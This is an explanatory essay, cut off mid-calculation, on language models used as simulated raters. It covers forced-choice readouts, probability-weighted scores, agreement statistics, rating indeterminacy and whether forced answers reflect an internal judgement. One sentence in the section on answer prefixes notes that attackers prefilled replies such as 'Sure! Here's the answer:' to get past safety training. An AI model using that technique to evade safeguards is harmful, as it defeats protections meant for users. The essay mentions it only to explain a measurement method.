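# Language models as simulated human raters: what forced one-word judgements measure and what they reflect inside the model

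## How a language model is made to act as a human rater

A simulated rater is a language model that stands in for a human judge or survey respondent. Researchers give the model a fixed prompt, show it one item at a time (an essay, a chatbot's reply, a question about immigration) and use a fixed rule to turn its output into a rating. Very often they restrict the answer to a single word, letter or digit, such as Yes, B or 4. These one-word judgements are easy to count, and a researcher can collect a hundred thousand of them without recruiting human raters.

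Language models appeal as raters mostly because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that these measures often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Using a large language model (LLM) to rate texts is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Social scientists who put opinion questions to models tend to speak of personas or synthetic respondents, but the underlying method is the same.

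The researcher first has to decide how many items to show the model at once. In pointwise rating the model scores one text alone, in pairwise rating it picks the better of two, and in listwise rating it ranks a whole set. Li and colleagues point out that these methods can disagree, since a model can give one text a 5 and another a 4, then pick the one with the 4 when shown both together.

### One rating from start to finish

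Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people would find this office email polite: "Per my last email, the file is attached." She writes a system prompt, the instructions placed before the task to set the model's role and answer format: "You rate workplace messages. Is the message polite? Answer with one word, Yes or No." Software joins the system prompt, the email and a marker that opens the model's turn into one string, then splits it into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words.

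What happens next is the same for every task a language model performs. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, set out the steps. The network takes in the tokens so far and computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

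$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Then the software picks a token. Under greedy decoding it takes the likeliest one. Under sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is (at temperature 0 it amounts to greedy decoding). The chosen token goes on the end of the string and the whole computation runs again for the next one.

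The network computes which token is likely to follow the prompt, as it does for any other text. The researcher interprets the result as a judgement of an email.

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, the logits might be 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 3 for "Let", as in "Let me consider the tone". Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, which sum to 30.19. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.24 for "Yes", 0.09 for "No" and 0.67 for "Let", so the model would most likely start a sentence despite the instruction.

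But the researcher wanted one word. If she looks only at the two permitted answers and rescales them to sum to 1, she gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 for Yes. Her spreadsheet now shows a fairly confident Yes and leaves out the two thirds of the probability that went to other tokens. Taking the most likely permitted answer token, even if the model would have written something else first, is called a forced read.

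The forced read preserves the ratio of Yes to No, which is about 2.7 to 1 before and after the rescaling. But the 0.73 doesn't show how much probability the two answers had between them. If the logit of "Let" rises from 3 to 10, Yes and No together hold only about one part in two thousand of the total probability, yet the forced read is still 0.73.

"Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so researchers have to decide which ones to count. For a question about the 2016 US presidential vote, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the same candidate's name, such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru". They also note that many commercial services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens (the top 20 in OpenAI's case), so an unlikely answer option may come back with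 no probability.

### Three different requests

The email researcher asked the model whether the message *is* polite, but she wanted to know whether *people would find it* polite. Papers on simulated raters often switch between these two questions. In a third version, the model has to take on the role of a person.

The simplest prompt asks the model for its own judgement, as most LLM-as-a-judge work does. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models read a sentence and rated it from 1 to 10 under the same instructions as the human participants.

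Other researchers ask the model to predict people's answers. Ahnert and colleagues opened their system prompt with "You are a political scientist predicting responses to the following question". The main prompt in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) likewise had the model predict the average answer survey participants would give. In an alternative prompt, the same researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society. The two questions are similar but not equivalent, because a society's average survey answer is a statistic that somebody can look up, while appropriateness is a judgement.

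Another method is the persona prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to answer as a described person would. The description can be very brief. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses a template that begins "Please answer all questions as if you are", followed by a phrase such as "a person aged over 45". The description can also be detailed. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) gives the model background data and a behavioural profile of one individual and has it answer every question as that individual.

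These requests differ in what counts as a right answer. Someone can find the email rude and still correctly predict that most of her colleagues would call it fine. *People will agree what I think* (2024) used this difference by asking models to choose an option and, separately, to estimate what percentage of their peers would choose each one.

Predicting the likeliest answer for each persona can also misrepresent how a group would answer. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in a group would answer Yes, and nothing in the persona descriptions distinguishes them from the other 40. Yes is then the best guess for each person, so a model asked for the likeliest answer once for each of 100 personas would answer Yes every time. A model asked to estimate the group's split could have answered 60%. This is presumably why *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) scores its judges on each demographic group's whole distribution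 of labels. It treats the judge as an estimator of what a group thinks and does not address whether the judge rates quality well.

Prompts often mix asking the model to predict a person's answer with asking it to answer as that person. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt asks the model to "predict how this person would answer", and the user message then begins "You are a survey respondent". It is hard to tell which request the model is following, and the answer has the same format either way.

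Santurkar and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared the opinions a model expresses without a persona, which they called its default opinion distribution, with those it expresses when "steered" toward a group. They steered the model with an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, a short free-text biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Without a persona, a model sometimes declines to give an opinion. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) records responses in which the model stated that it held no opinion on a topic because it was just an AI system. A researcher who permits only A, B, C or D as answers would not learn that the model was inclined to decline.

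### Turning the output into a rating

The readout is the rule that turns a model's output into a rating. Papers often describe it only in an appendix, even though the same model, given the same prompt and email, can produce different ratings under different readouts.

The most natural method is generate-and-parse, in which the model writes freely and a program searches the text for a verdict. Parsing the text can be difficult. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) let their judge models write up to 500 tokens and searched for explicit phrases such as "the answer is X". Searching for the letters X and Y alone wouldn't work, because a judge that reasons about two responses names both repeatedly. Where they found no verdict, they tried again with 1,500 tokens, but a few dozen outputs still contained none. Generate-and-parse recovers the answer the model actually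 arrives at, but it takes more compute and leaves some verdicts missing.

Reading the first-token logits takes far less computation, because the model doesn't write anything. The software runs the network once, compares the logits of the permitted answers and records the answer with the largest. This is the forced read from the worked example. Whether forcing the answer matters depends on the compliance rate, the share of items on which the model would itself have begun with a permitted answer. The email in the example is a non-compliant item, because "Let" was the most likely first token. Villuri and colleagues measured compliance rates from 51% to 100% across small open-weight models, and on the non-compliant items the forced read mostly returned whichever response came first. They argue that every paper should report the rate. This seems reasonable, because measuring it requires no human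 labels and only one run of the network per prompt.

A permitted first token can also mislead. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is an article rather than the chosen answer.

Constrained decoding guarantees that a model's output follows a required format. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest. Engineers like it because the parser never fails. For a one-token answer under greedy decoding, it is equivalent to the forced read. Longer formats can also give the model cues. Ahnert and colleagues forced their models to fill in a small JSON record (JSON is a text format with labelled fields), with a field named "answer_option" that accepted only the survey's response options. By the time the model chooses an option, the field's label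 is already in the text it is continuing, so the label signals that an answer comes next.

A researcher can deliberately cue an answer by supplying an answer prefix. The researcher writes the start of the model's reply, for example "The correct option is:", and then reads the next-token logits. The model processes the prefix as text it has already produced. Attackers had previously used this technique to get past safety training, starting a model's reply with something like "Sure! Here's the answer:". Cappelletti and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice tests.

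Although a forced read and a prefix both end in a permitted answer, a forced read only discards some of the logits, whereas a prefix changes the input, so the network computes new ones. In the email example, the logits after "My answer is" might favour No, and you couldn't predict that from the original three numbers. In Cappelletti and colleagues' test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% with a forced read and 72.1% with a prefix. An extra instruction in the prompt, without a prefix, raised the score to 70.2%. The wording of the prefix probably deserves some thought too, because "The correct option is" presupposes that one option is correct, which suits an exam but is odd for a question about politeness.

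### The expected-value score

All of these readouts produce one answer per item. For numerical ratings, one can instead average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

Say the researcher switches to a politeness scale from 1 to 5, and the model's probabilities for the five digits are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The likeliest rating is 4. The expected-value score is the average of the rating options, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them:

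$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 3 + 0.40 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 5 = 3.7$$

A second email might get probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 for ratings 1 to 5. The two emails tie on their most likely rating, 4, but the second email's expected value is 4.1, which differs from the first's.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced probability-weighted scores in *G-EVAL* to reduce ties. When they had GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model grade summaries and dialogue, one digit tended to dominate the scores, typically 3 on a five-point scale. The models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly asked for decimals. Weighting each possible score by its probability recovered the fine differences between items. GPT-4 did not give access to its token probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 answers per item and used the frequencies.

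Twenty sampled ratings give only a rough average. In the example above, individual ratings have a mean of about 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.25, which is more than half the gap between the two emails.

In an early test by Liu and colleagues, weighting scores by their probabilities brought GPT-4's ratings only slightly closer to human ones, raising the rank correlation from 0.502 to 0.514. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran a much broader comparison on four models from 2024, and the expected value beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. Much of this advantage again comes from ties. When GPT-4o rated responses separately on a nine-point scale, using the most likely score left 17% of pairs tied, and the expected value picked the better response in 72% of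 those pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scoring from the distribution usually outperforms taking the most likely score. The method is routinely used on finer scales too. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o grades responses from 0 to 100, and a 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40" gives a score of 34.

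Averaging is usually the better choice, but it has drawbacks. If the model puts half the probability on 1 and half on 5, the expected value is 3, a rating to which the model gave no probability. The average also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. And it has the same problem as the forced read when the five digits hold only a third of the total probability. The researcher can rescale and ignore the other two thirds, or leave the figures as they are and report a politeness of about 1.2 for an email that should have got 3.7.

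The five probabilities are next-token probabilities, and nothing in the computation makes them match the shares of people who would give each rating. Researchers have to compare them with human ratings to find out whether they resemble a human distribution. A researcher who wants the human shares can also ask the model for them directly. Ahnert and colleagues did this with what they call the verbalized distribution method, in which the model writes out a probability for every response option as ordinary text. This method works without access to logits, which is useful because, as Villuri and colleagues note, companies do not expose the logits of the frontier models they serve over the internet.

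### Where the practice came from

Model judging took its present form over about six months in late 2022 and early 2023. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without collecting human labels for harmlessness. They showed a language model a conversation with two candidate replies, labelled (A) and (B), and ended the prompt with "The answer is:". They normalized the probabilities of the two letters and used the result as the preference label. In the terms above, this is a forced read after a supplied prefix. The method produced 182,831 comparisons, which they used in training along with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

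"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested letting the model reason before choosing an option. The reasoning usually made clear which option the model favoured, so the probabilities of the answer letters were then close to 0 or 1 and badly calibrated. The researchers therefore clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent. When the model answered without reasoning first, its graded probabilities made much better labels than hard zeros and ones.

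One of their prompts also shows that requests for a judgement and requests for a prediction have long been confused. It first asks for a judgement about which reply is less harmful, then tells the model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", which is a prediction about an imaginary person.

*G-EVAL* followed in March 2023. Three months later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its name and its best-known evidence in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), gathered about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4 vote as well. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. They also found position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. When they swapped the order of two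 nearly identical answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Their remedy, which is still common, was to ask for a verdict in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

The 80% agreement figure did a lot to make simulated raters respectable. How impressive it is depends on how often the model and the human raters would have agreed by chance.

### Measuring whether a rating is any good

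Reliability is how far a rating stays the same when the measurement is repeated. The direct test is to run the same judge on the same items several times. *Rating Roulette* (2025) does this and summarizes the repeated ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that can handle many raters and missing data. In earlier tests cited in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a decoding temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A high figure at temperature 0 is unsurprising, because the software picks the most likely token each time.

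Validity is how far a rating measures what it is taken to measure. A judge that always picks the first response is perfectly reliable, but its ratings carry no information about the responses. Norman and colleagues found a mild version of this in two widely used models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which repeated their judgements almost perfectly but clearly favoured one position. Validity is also much harder to test than reliability, because it requires an independent measure of the same thing. Researchers nearly always use human ratings for this, so they need a statistic for how well the two sets of ratings match, and none of the common ones captures every aspect of the match.

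Correlation measures whether the model's ratings rise when the human ratings rise. Pearson's version measures a straight-line relationship, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the rank order. All three ignore whether one side's ratings are higher overall. If humans rate four emails 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, all three correlations are a perfect 1, even though the model and the humans disagree on every email. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that the three versions give the same number for yes/no labels, so reporting all three for such data adds no information.

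AUC suits cases where humans answer Yes or No and the model gives a graded score, such as its probability of Yes. It is the chance that the model scores a random item humans labelled Yes above a random item they labelled No, with ties counting half. Suppose the model gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two emails that humans call polite, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two they call impolite. It orders three of the four polite-impolite pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. AUC does not depend on the cut-off between Yes and No, so a model can have an AUC of 1 and still answer Yes to every item if all its scores are above 0.5.

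Raw agreement is the easiest figure to understand and the easiest to be fooled by. Imagine that the human and the model each label 100 emails, and each says Yes to 90 of them:

| | Model: Yes | Model: No |
|---|---|---|
| Human: Yes | 82 | 8 |
| Human: No | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 emails, which sounds about as good as the MT-Bench result. But two raters who said Yes 90% of the time without reading anything would both say Yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of emails and both say No on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. That is 82% agreement for free. Cohen's kappa subtracts it. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

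$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.11 is very poor. If both raters had said Yes half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. A model that answered Yes for all 100 emails would have agreed with the human on 90 of them, more than the real model did, but its kappa would have been 0.

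Some researchers think kappa corrects too much for chance agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for heavily lopsided labels because it is known to drop sharply there even when raw agreement is high. The paper instead reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. The choice of measure makes a large difference for the 100 emails in the table above, where kappa is 0.11, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is about 0.80.

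Which figure to believe depends on what the ratings are for. If they are meant to catch rude emails, 0.11 describes the model's performance much better than 0.80, because the model found 2 of the 10 emails that the human objected to. If hardly anyone cares about the rare label, the higher figures are defensible. Printing the four cells of the table, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend among other things, is safest because readers can then compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

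Before the four cells can be filled, someone has to decide what to do with items that got no clear verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch write that when judges may answer "cannot assess", those items can be dropped, counted as No, or kept as a separate category. They show that these options measure different things and can give different kappas from the same judgements. A forced read puts every such item under Yes or No without recording that the verdict was unclear. The email whose most likely first token was "Let" is counted as a Yes, and no agreement statistic computed afterwards can distinguish it from an email on which the model really would have answered Yes.

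## What a forced answer can show in principle

"Per my last email, the file is attached" could be a neutral pointer or a rebuke to a colleague who missed the earlier email. A careful rater asked whether this is polite might find both Yes and No reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traced it to ambiguity and vagueness. Here, the rater doesn't know the history between the two colleagues (ambiguity), and nobody has told her what counts as polite (vagueness).

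A one-word judgement leaves no room for "either". The rater has to pick, and the pick is all that reaches the spreadsheet.

### What forcing a choice hides

Guerdan and colleagues treat a forced answer as the result of two steps. The rater first settles on a response set, meaning all the options she finds reasonable. For a Yes/No question the possible response sets are {Yes}, {No} and {Yes, No}. She then picks one option from her set. A forced-choice translation matrix holds the probability of each pick given each response set:

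$$\begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{Yes}} \\ O_{\text{No}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{\text{only Yes}} \\ \theta_{\text{only No}} \\ \theta_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix}$$

The $\theta$ values are the shares of raters with each response set, $f$ is the chance that someone who accepts both answers picks Yes, and the $O$ values are the shares of forced answers that the researcher sees. (The full model has another matrix for careless mistakes, which this example ignores.)

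Suppose that people who accept both answers pick at random, so $f = 0.5$, and consider three emails:

| | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Forced answer is Yes | Would accept No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Email B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Email C | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Email A splits the office into two camps. Everyone agrees that email B could be taken either way. The forced answers are identical for all three emails. A company that wants to hold back any email that most people could reasonably call impolite should stop B and C and let A through, but it can't use these data to distinguish them.

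In the matrix, the column for people who accept both answers is a weighted average of the other two columns, so replacing those people with a suitable mixture of firm Yes and firm No raters leaves every total unchanged. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no mistakes, the response sets can be recovered from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set contains exactly one option.

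Recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because the percentages in the table are already exact. Asking the same people again might help, since people who pick at random will sometimes switch answers, unlike people with a firm view. But people remember their answers, and someone who accepts both answers may always say Yes out of politeness.

The same problem applies to the simulated rater. A model that gives Yes and No equal probability might be like email A's office or like email B's, and we can't tell which from the two logits. Sampling the model a thousand times only gives a more precise estimate of the same 50%.

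### How this can make the wrong judge look best

Forced answers are more misleading when people and models choose differently between answers they both accept. Suppose that every human rater and the model accept both Yes and No for every email, so their judgements are the same. If the people then pick Yes 90% of the time and the model picks No 90% of the time, they agree on 18% of emails. Agreement can also be high when their judgements differ. If the people accept both answers but always pick Yes, a model that accepts only Yes agrees with them perfectly, even though it would be useless for finding emails that somebody could reasonably object to.

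Guerdan and colleagues used 50 simulated judges to test how well agreement measures work for choosing a judge. The usual measures worked well when humans and judges tended to give the same answer on doubtful items, but when they tended to give opposite answers, choosing by measures such as raw agreement or Krippendorff's alpha often led to a poor judge.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks with existing human labels, including toxicity, factual consistency and the relevance of summaries. Each model was asked once for the single best option and once for every option that could reasonably apply, which allowed answers such as "AB". The researchers picked the model that looked best as a judge under each validation method, then checked how well it did at practical tasks such as deciding which comments to filter out. Judges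 chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets, which include every option a rater considers reasonable. In an example on the paper's code repository page, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which standard validation ranked fourth.

The 31% is a worst case and depends on a large assumption. The old datasets contained only forced human answers, so the researchers had to reconstruct the human response sets using a parameter, $\beta$, the chance that a person who picked the negative option ("not toxic", say) would also have accepted the positive one. They tried several values because their theorem shows that the right one can't be determined from forced answers.

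An earlier version of their toxicity analysis, with five judges, shows how much the ranking of judges can depend on $\beta$. They counted a comment as toxic if more than half of people would accept that label. With $\beta = 0$, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, matching the human decision on 61% of comments, while Mistral Small matched it on 6%. With $\beta = 0.4$, Mistral Small matched it on 100% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 42%. Changing $\beta$ doesn't change any forced answers, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked best on raw agreement whatever the value of $\beta$.

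That reversal is rather weak evidence that Mistral Small is the best judge. If 20% of people called a comment toxic and $\beta$ is 0.4, the share who would accept "toxic" is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 52%, which is enough for the comment to count as toxic. Nearly every comment presumably counted as toxic at that setting, so a model that accepts the label for nearly everything would be right nearly every time. The example is still good evidence that forced answers can't settle which judge is best.

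### The proposed remedy

The simplest fix is to specify the task better. "Would a new employee be upset by this email?" is easier to answer than "Is it polite?" In the simulations, one human rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three on an underspecified one. But words like "helpful" will remain somewhat ambiguous however they are defined.

To address the remaining doubt, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets from both people and models. The researcher computes the share of raters who would accept each option, then compares the human and model shares using mean squared error. For email B, the human shares are 100% for both Yes and No. A model that accepts both answers half the time and only Yes otherwise has shares of 100% and 50%, so its error is $(0^2 + 0.5^2)/2 = 0.125$.

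The repository page suggests that only about 100 items need both kinds of human rating to estimate how forced answers map to response sets. Failing that, a researcher can repeat the analysis with different values of $\beta$ and check whether the same judge still ranks first. If neither is possible, the advice is to compare the full distributions of forced answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This works better than comparing majority votes but still can't restore the lost information.

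The remedy can fail. In the early five-judge analysis, choosing by mean squared error led to Mistral Small at $\beta = 0$, where it matched only 6% of decisions. The instruction "select all that apply" may also lead a model to answer "AB" by suggesting that several answers are welcome, so the model's response set needs checking like any other output.

### Reliability statistics that describe the wrong thing

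Since human labels cause so much trouble, it is tempting to use statistics that don't need any. Psychologists have developed many of these for exams. In classical test theory, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

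Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured the errors a language model makes as a scorer. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions, with a checklist of ten claims for each question. Because Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer made each claim on its checklist, replying Yes or No. It produced usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.72% of those verdicts wrong, nearly always by crediting an answer with a claim the answer didn't make.

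One popular statistic, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to rise and fall together. With $K$ items, $p_j$ for the share of answers that receive a Yes on item $j$, and $s^2$ for the variance of the total scores, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

The model's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 that a perfect judge's verdicts would have given. The model's score alone therefore doesn't show that it was a mediocre judge.

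The formula has no term for the scorer, so if the model is too generous to one answer on several claims, the mistake counts as a real difference between answers. The near-tie was partly luck, because Haiku's errors clustered in this way and pushed the coefficient up. The same number of independent errors would have brought it down to about 0.47.

The choice of answers matters much more. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20, a measure of reliability, went from 0.01 to 0.68. If all the answers are about equally good, there is very little true variation to find, so any judge will look unreliable.

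Two other statistics look like the accuracy of a pass/fail decision. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates whether a pass would match the result on a much larger checklist, from which these ten claims are treated as a sample. With a pass mark of five claims, Zhu's figures were:

| | Haiku's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
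| Pass/fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

Both statistics score the model higher than a judge that never errs. They are valid only as measures of the checklist and the set of answers.

A researcher can learn about the judge only with correct labels or some variation in the judge. Running the same prompt repeatedly adds only sampling noise. Zhu proposes rewording the instructions several times and measuring how much the verdicts change, but did not run that study. The experiment covers only one model and one rather artificial task, but the central argument doesn't depend on the choice of model or task, because one judge with one prompt provides no variation to attribute to the judge.

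Other psychometric designs do include the rater. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) has several models score the same essays several times, so it can separate differences between models from differences between essays. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement to hate speech ratings by nine language models. This method places comments, questions and raters on one scale. The researchers can fix that scale using human ratings and then see where each model falls on it.

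These designs can show that a model is severe or erratic, but they can't by themselves show that it is rating the right thing. High agreement with people can't show that either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that classifiers given only the surface form of responses reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the dataset behind the well-known 80% agreement figure. They propose that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality alone, and must change after a small edit that alters it. For example, reformatting an email shouldn't change its rudeness rating, but adding "as I've told you three times" probably should raise it.

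### Four meanings of "internal judgement"

Researchers want to know what a forced answer shows about the email or about other people, and also whether it matches the model's internal judgement. They use "internal judgement" to mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The least ambitious interpretation of a forced answer is that it reflects the model's probabilities over the permitted answers. A researcher who can see the logits knows whether Yes won by 51% to 49% or by 99% to 1%, and the extra detail is useful. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judge models score responses ten times each with different random seeds. The scores fluctuated and bunched near the top of the scale, and scores weighted by probability correlated best with the reference ratings.

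A 60% probability of Yes might reflect doubt about what the instruction means, or just how common the word Yes is, rather than 60% confidence that the email is polite. To read it as confidence, one would have to check that about 60% of the emails with that score are polite by some independent standard, which raises the problem of indeterminacy again.

A forced answer could reflect **information that someone can decode from the activations**, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers. It would be evidence of such information if it worked on new items and did better than a classifier given only crude features such as length. Girrbach and colleagues report that probes recover useful signals when the output logits are badly calibrated.

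If a probe can predict an email's politeness from the model's activations, that shows the information is available to the probe. The activations probably also contain information about whether the email is in English, which is not a judgement of politeness. A subtler problem arises when researchers train the probe on human labels, as they often do. The probe then finds whatever helps predict those labels, which could be quite different from anything the model uses to produce its answer.

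To show that an internal politeness state causes the answer, researchers have to alter the supposed state while keeping the prompt fixed, and see whether the answer moves in the predicted direction. They also need controls. Random changes of the same size shouldn't have the same effect. The change also shouldn't make the model answer Yes to "Is Paris in Germany?", because then it has only made the word Yes more likely. Reversing the question to "Is the message rude?" is a good test, since a real politeness state should now push the answer towards No.

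A forced answer can reflect a disposition that is stable across formats, which is closest to what we mean by a person's judgement. If a colleague thinks an email is rude, we expect her to say so whether we ask for a word, a number out of five or a comparison with another email. The evidence for such a disposition in a model would be answers that stay consistent across many formats, wordings and option orders, but change appropriately when the email does.

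Early evidence suggests that the answer format matters. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to look for faulty items in sets of paired sentences, in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. On a French set, models that chose between the two sentences found 38% to 46% of the pairs whose intended answer lacked human support. When models rated each sentence separately, they found 68% to 75% of these pairs but raised more false alarms.

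Almost any combination of these four things can be true without the others. A model can put 99% probability on Yes and switch to No when someone swaps the order of the options. A probe can detect politeness in activations that have no effect on the answer. A state can cause the answer to one prompt but have no effect on the answer to another. Answers can also be perfectly stable without one state causing them all, if the model reaches the same answer in different ways for different prompts.

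### There may be no single judgement to report

Asking whether the word matches the model's judgement assumes that the model has one judgement per email, however the question is put, and it may not. The network computes next-token probabilities for a particular string of text. "Is it polite?", "Rate its politeness from 1 to 5" and "Which of these two is more polite?" are different strings, and the architecture doesn't require the three computations to use a shared politeness score. If there is no single judgement, two formats can disagree without either answer being a distorted report of it.

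The idea also applies to people. Someone who accepts both Yes and No for email B has no hidden preference for the researcher to uncover, and she forms her answer only when she has to pick.

Models may sometimes have such judgements. Training on human text could well lead a network to compute something like politeness once and reuse it, because that would help with many different prompts. Researchers would have strong evidence against the view that models lack such judgements if they found one state that predicted the answers across very different formats and also changed them all in the expected way when altered. The view would gain support if answers still disagreed between formats after researchers had corrected for known quirks such as position bias. It may also depend on the item, and a model may have something like a single judgement for an email full of insults but none for "Per my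 last email".

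## Studies that compare model ratings with human ratings

Most of the evidence on simulated raters comes from studies in which people and a model rate the same items and researchers compute how well the two sets of ratings match. This design treats the human ratings as the standard and does not measure what happens inside the model, but researchers can use it for almost any kind of judgement.

The largest study of this kind is by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models in March and April 2026. The models came from nine providers and ranged from small open-weight ones to the strongest public models of the time. The researchers turned built-in reasoning off or down wherever they could, so this is mostly evidence about quick verdicts. They used MT-Bench's expert votes on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, plus two other benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled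 for objective correctness, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. These are the values of Cohen's kappa for six of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
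| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

### Is it really chance agreement?

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. I don't think chance can explain all of it, and the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro show why. Its raw agreement was 0.849 and its kappa 0.511. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that these two numbers imply:

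$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.849 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} \approx 0.69$$

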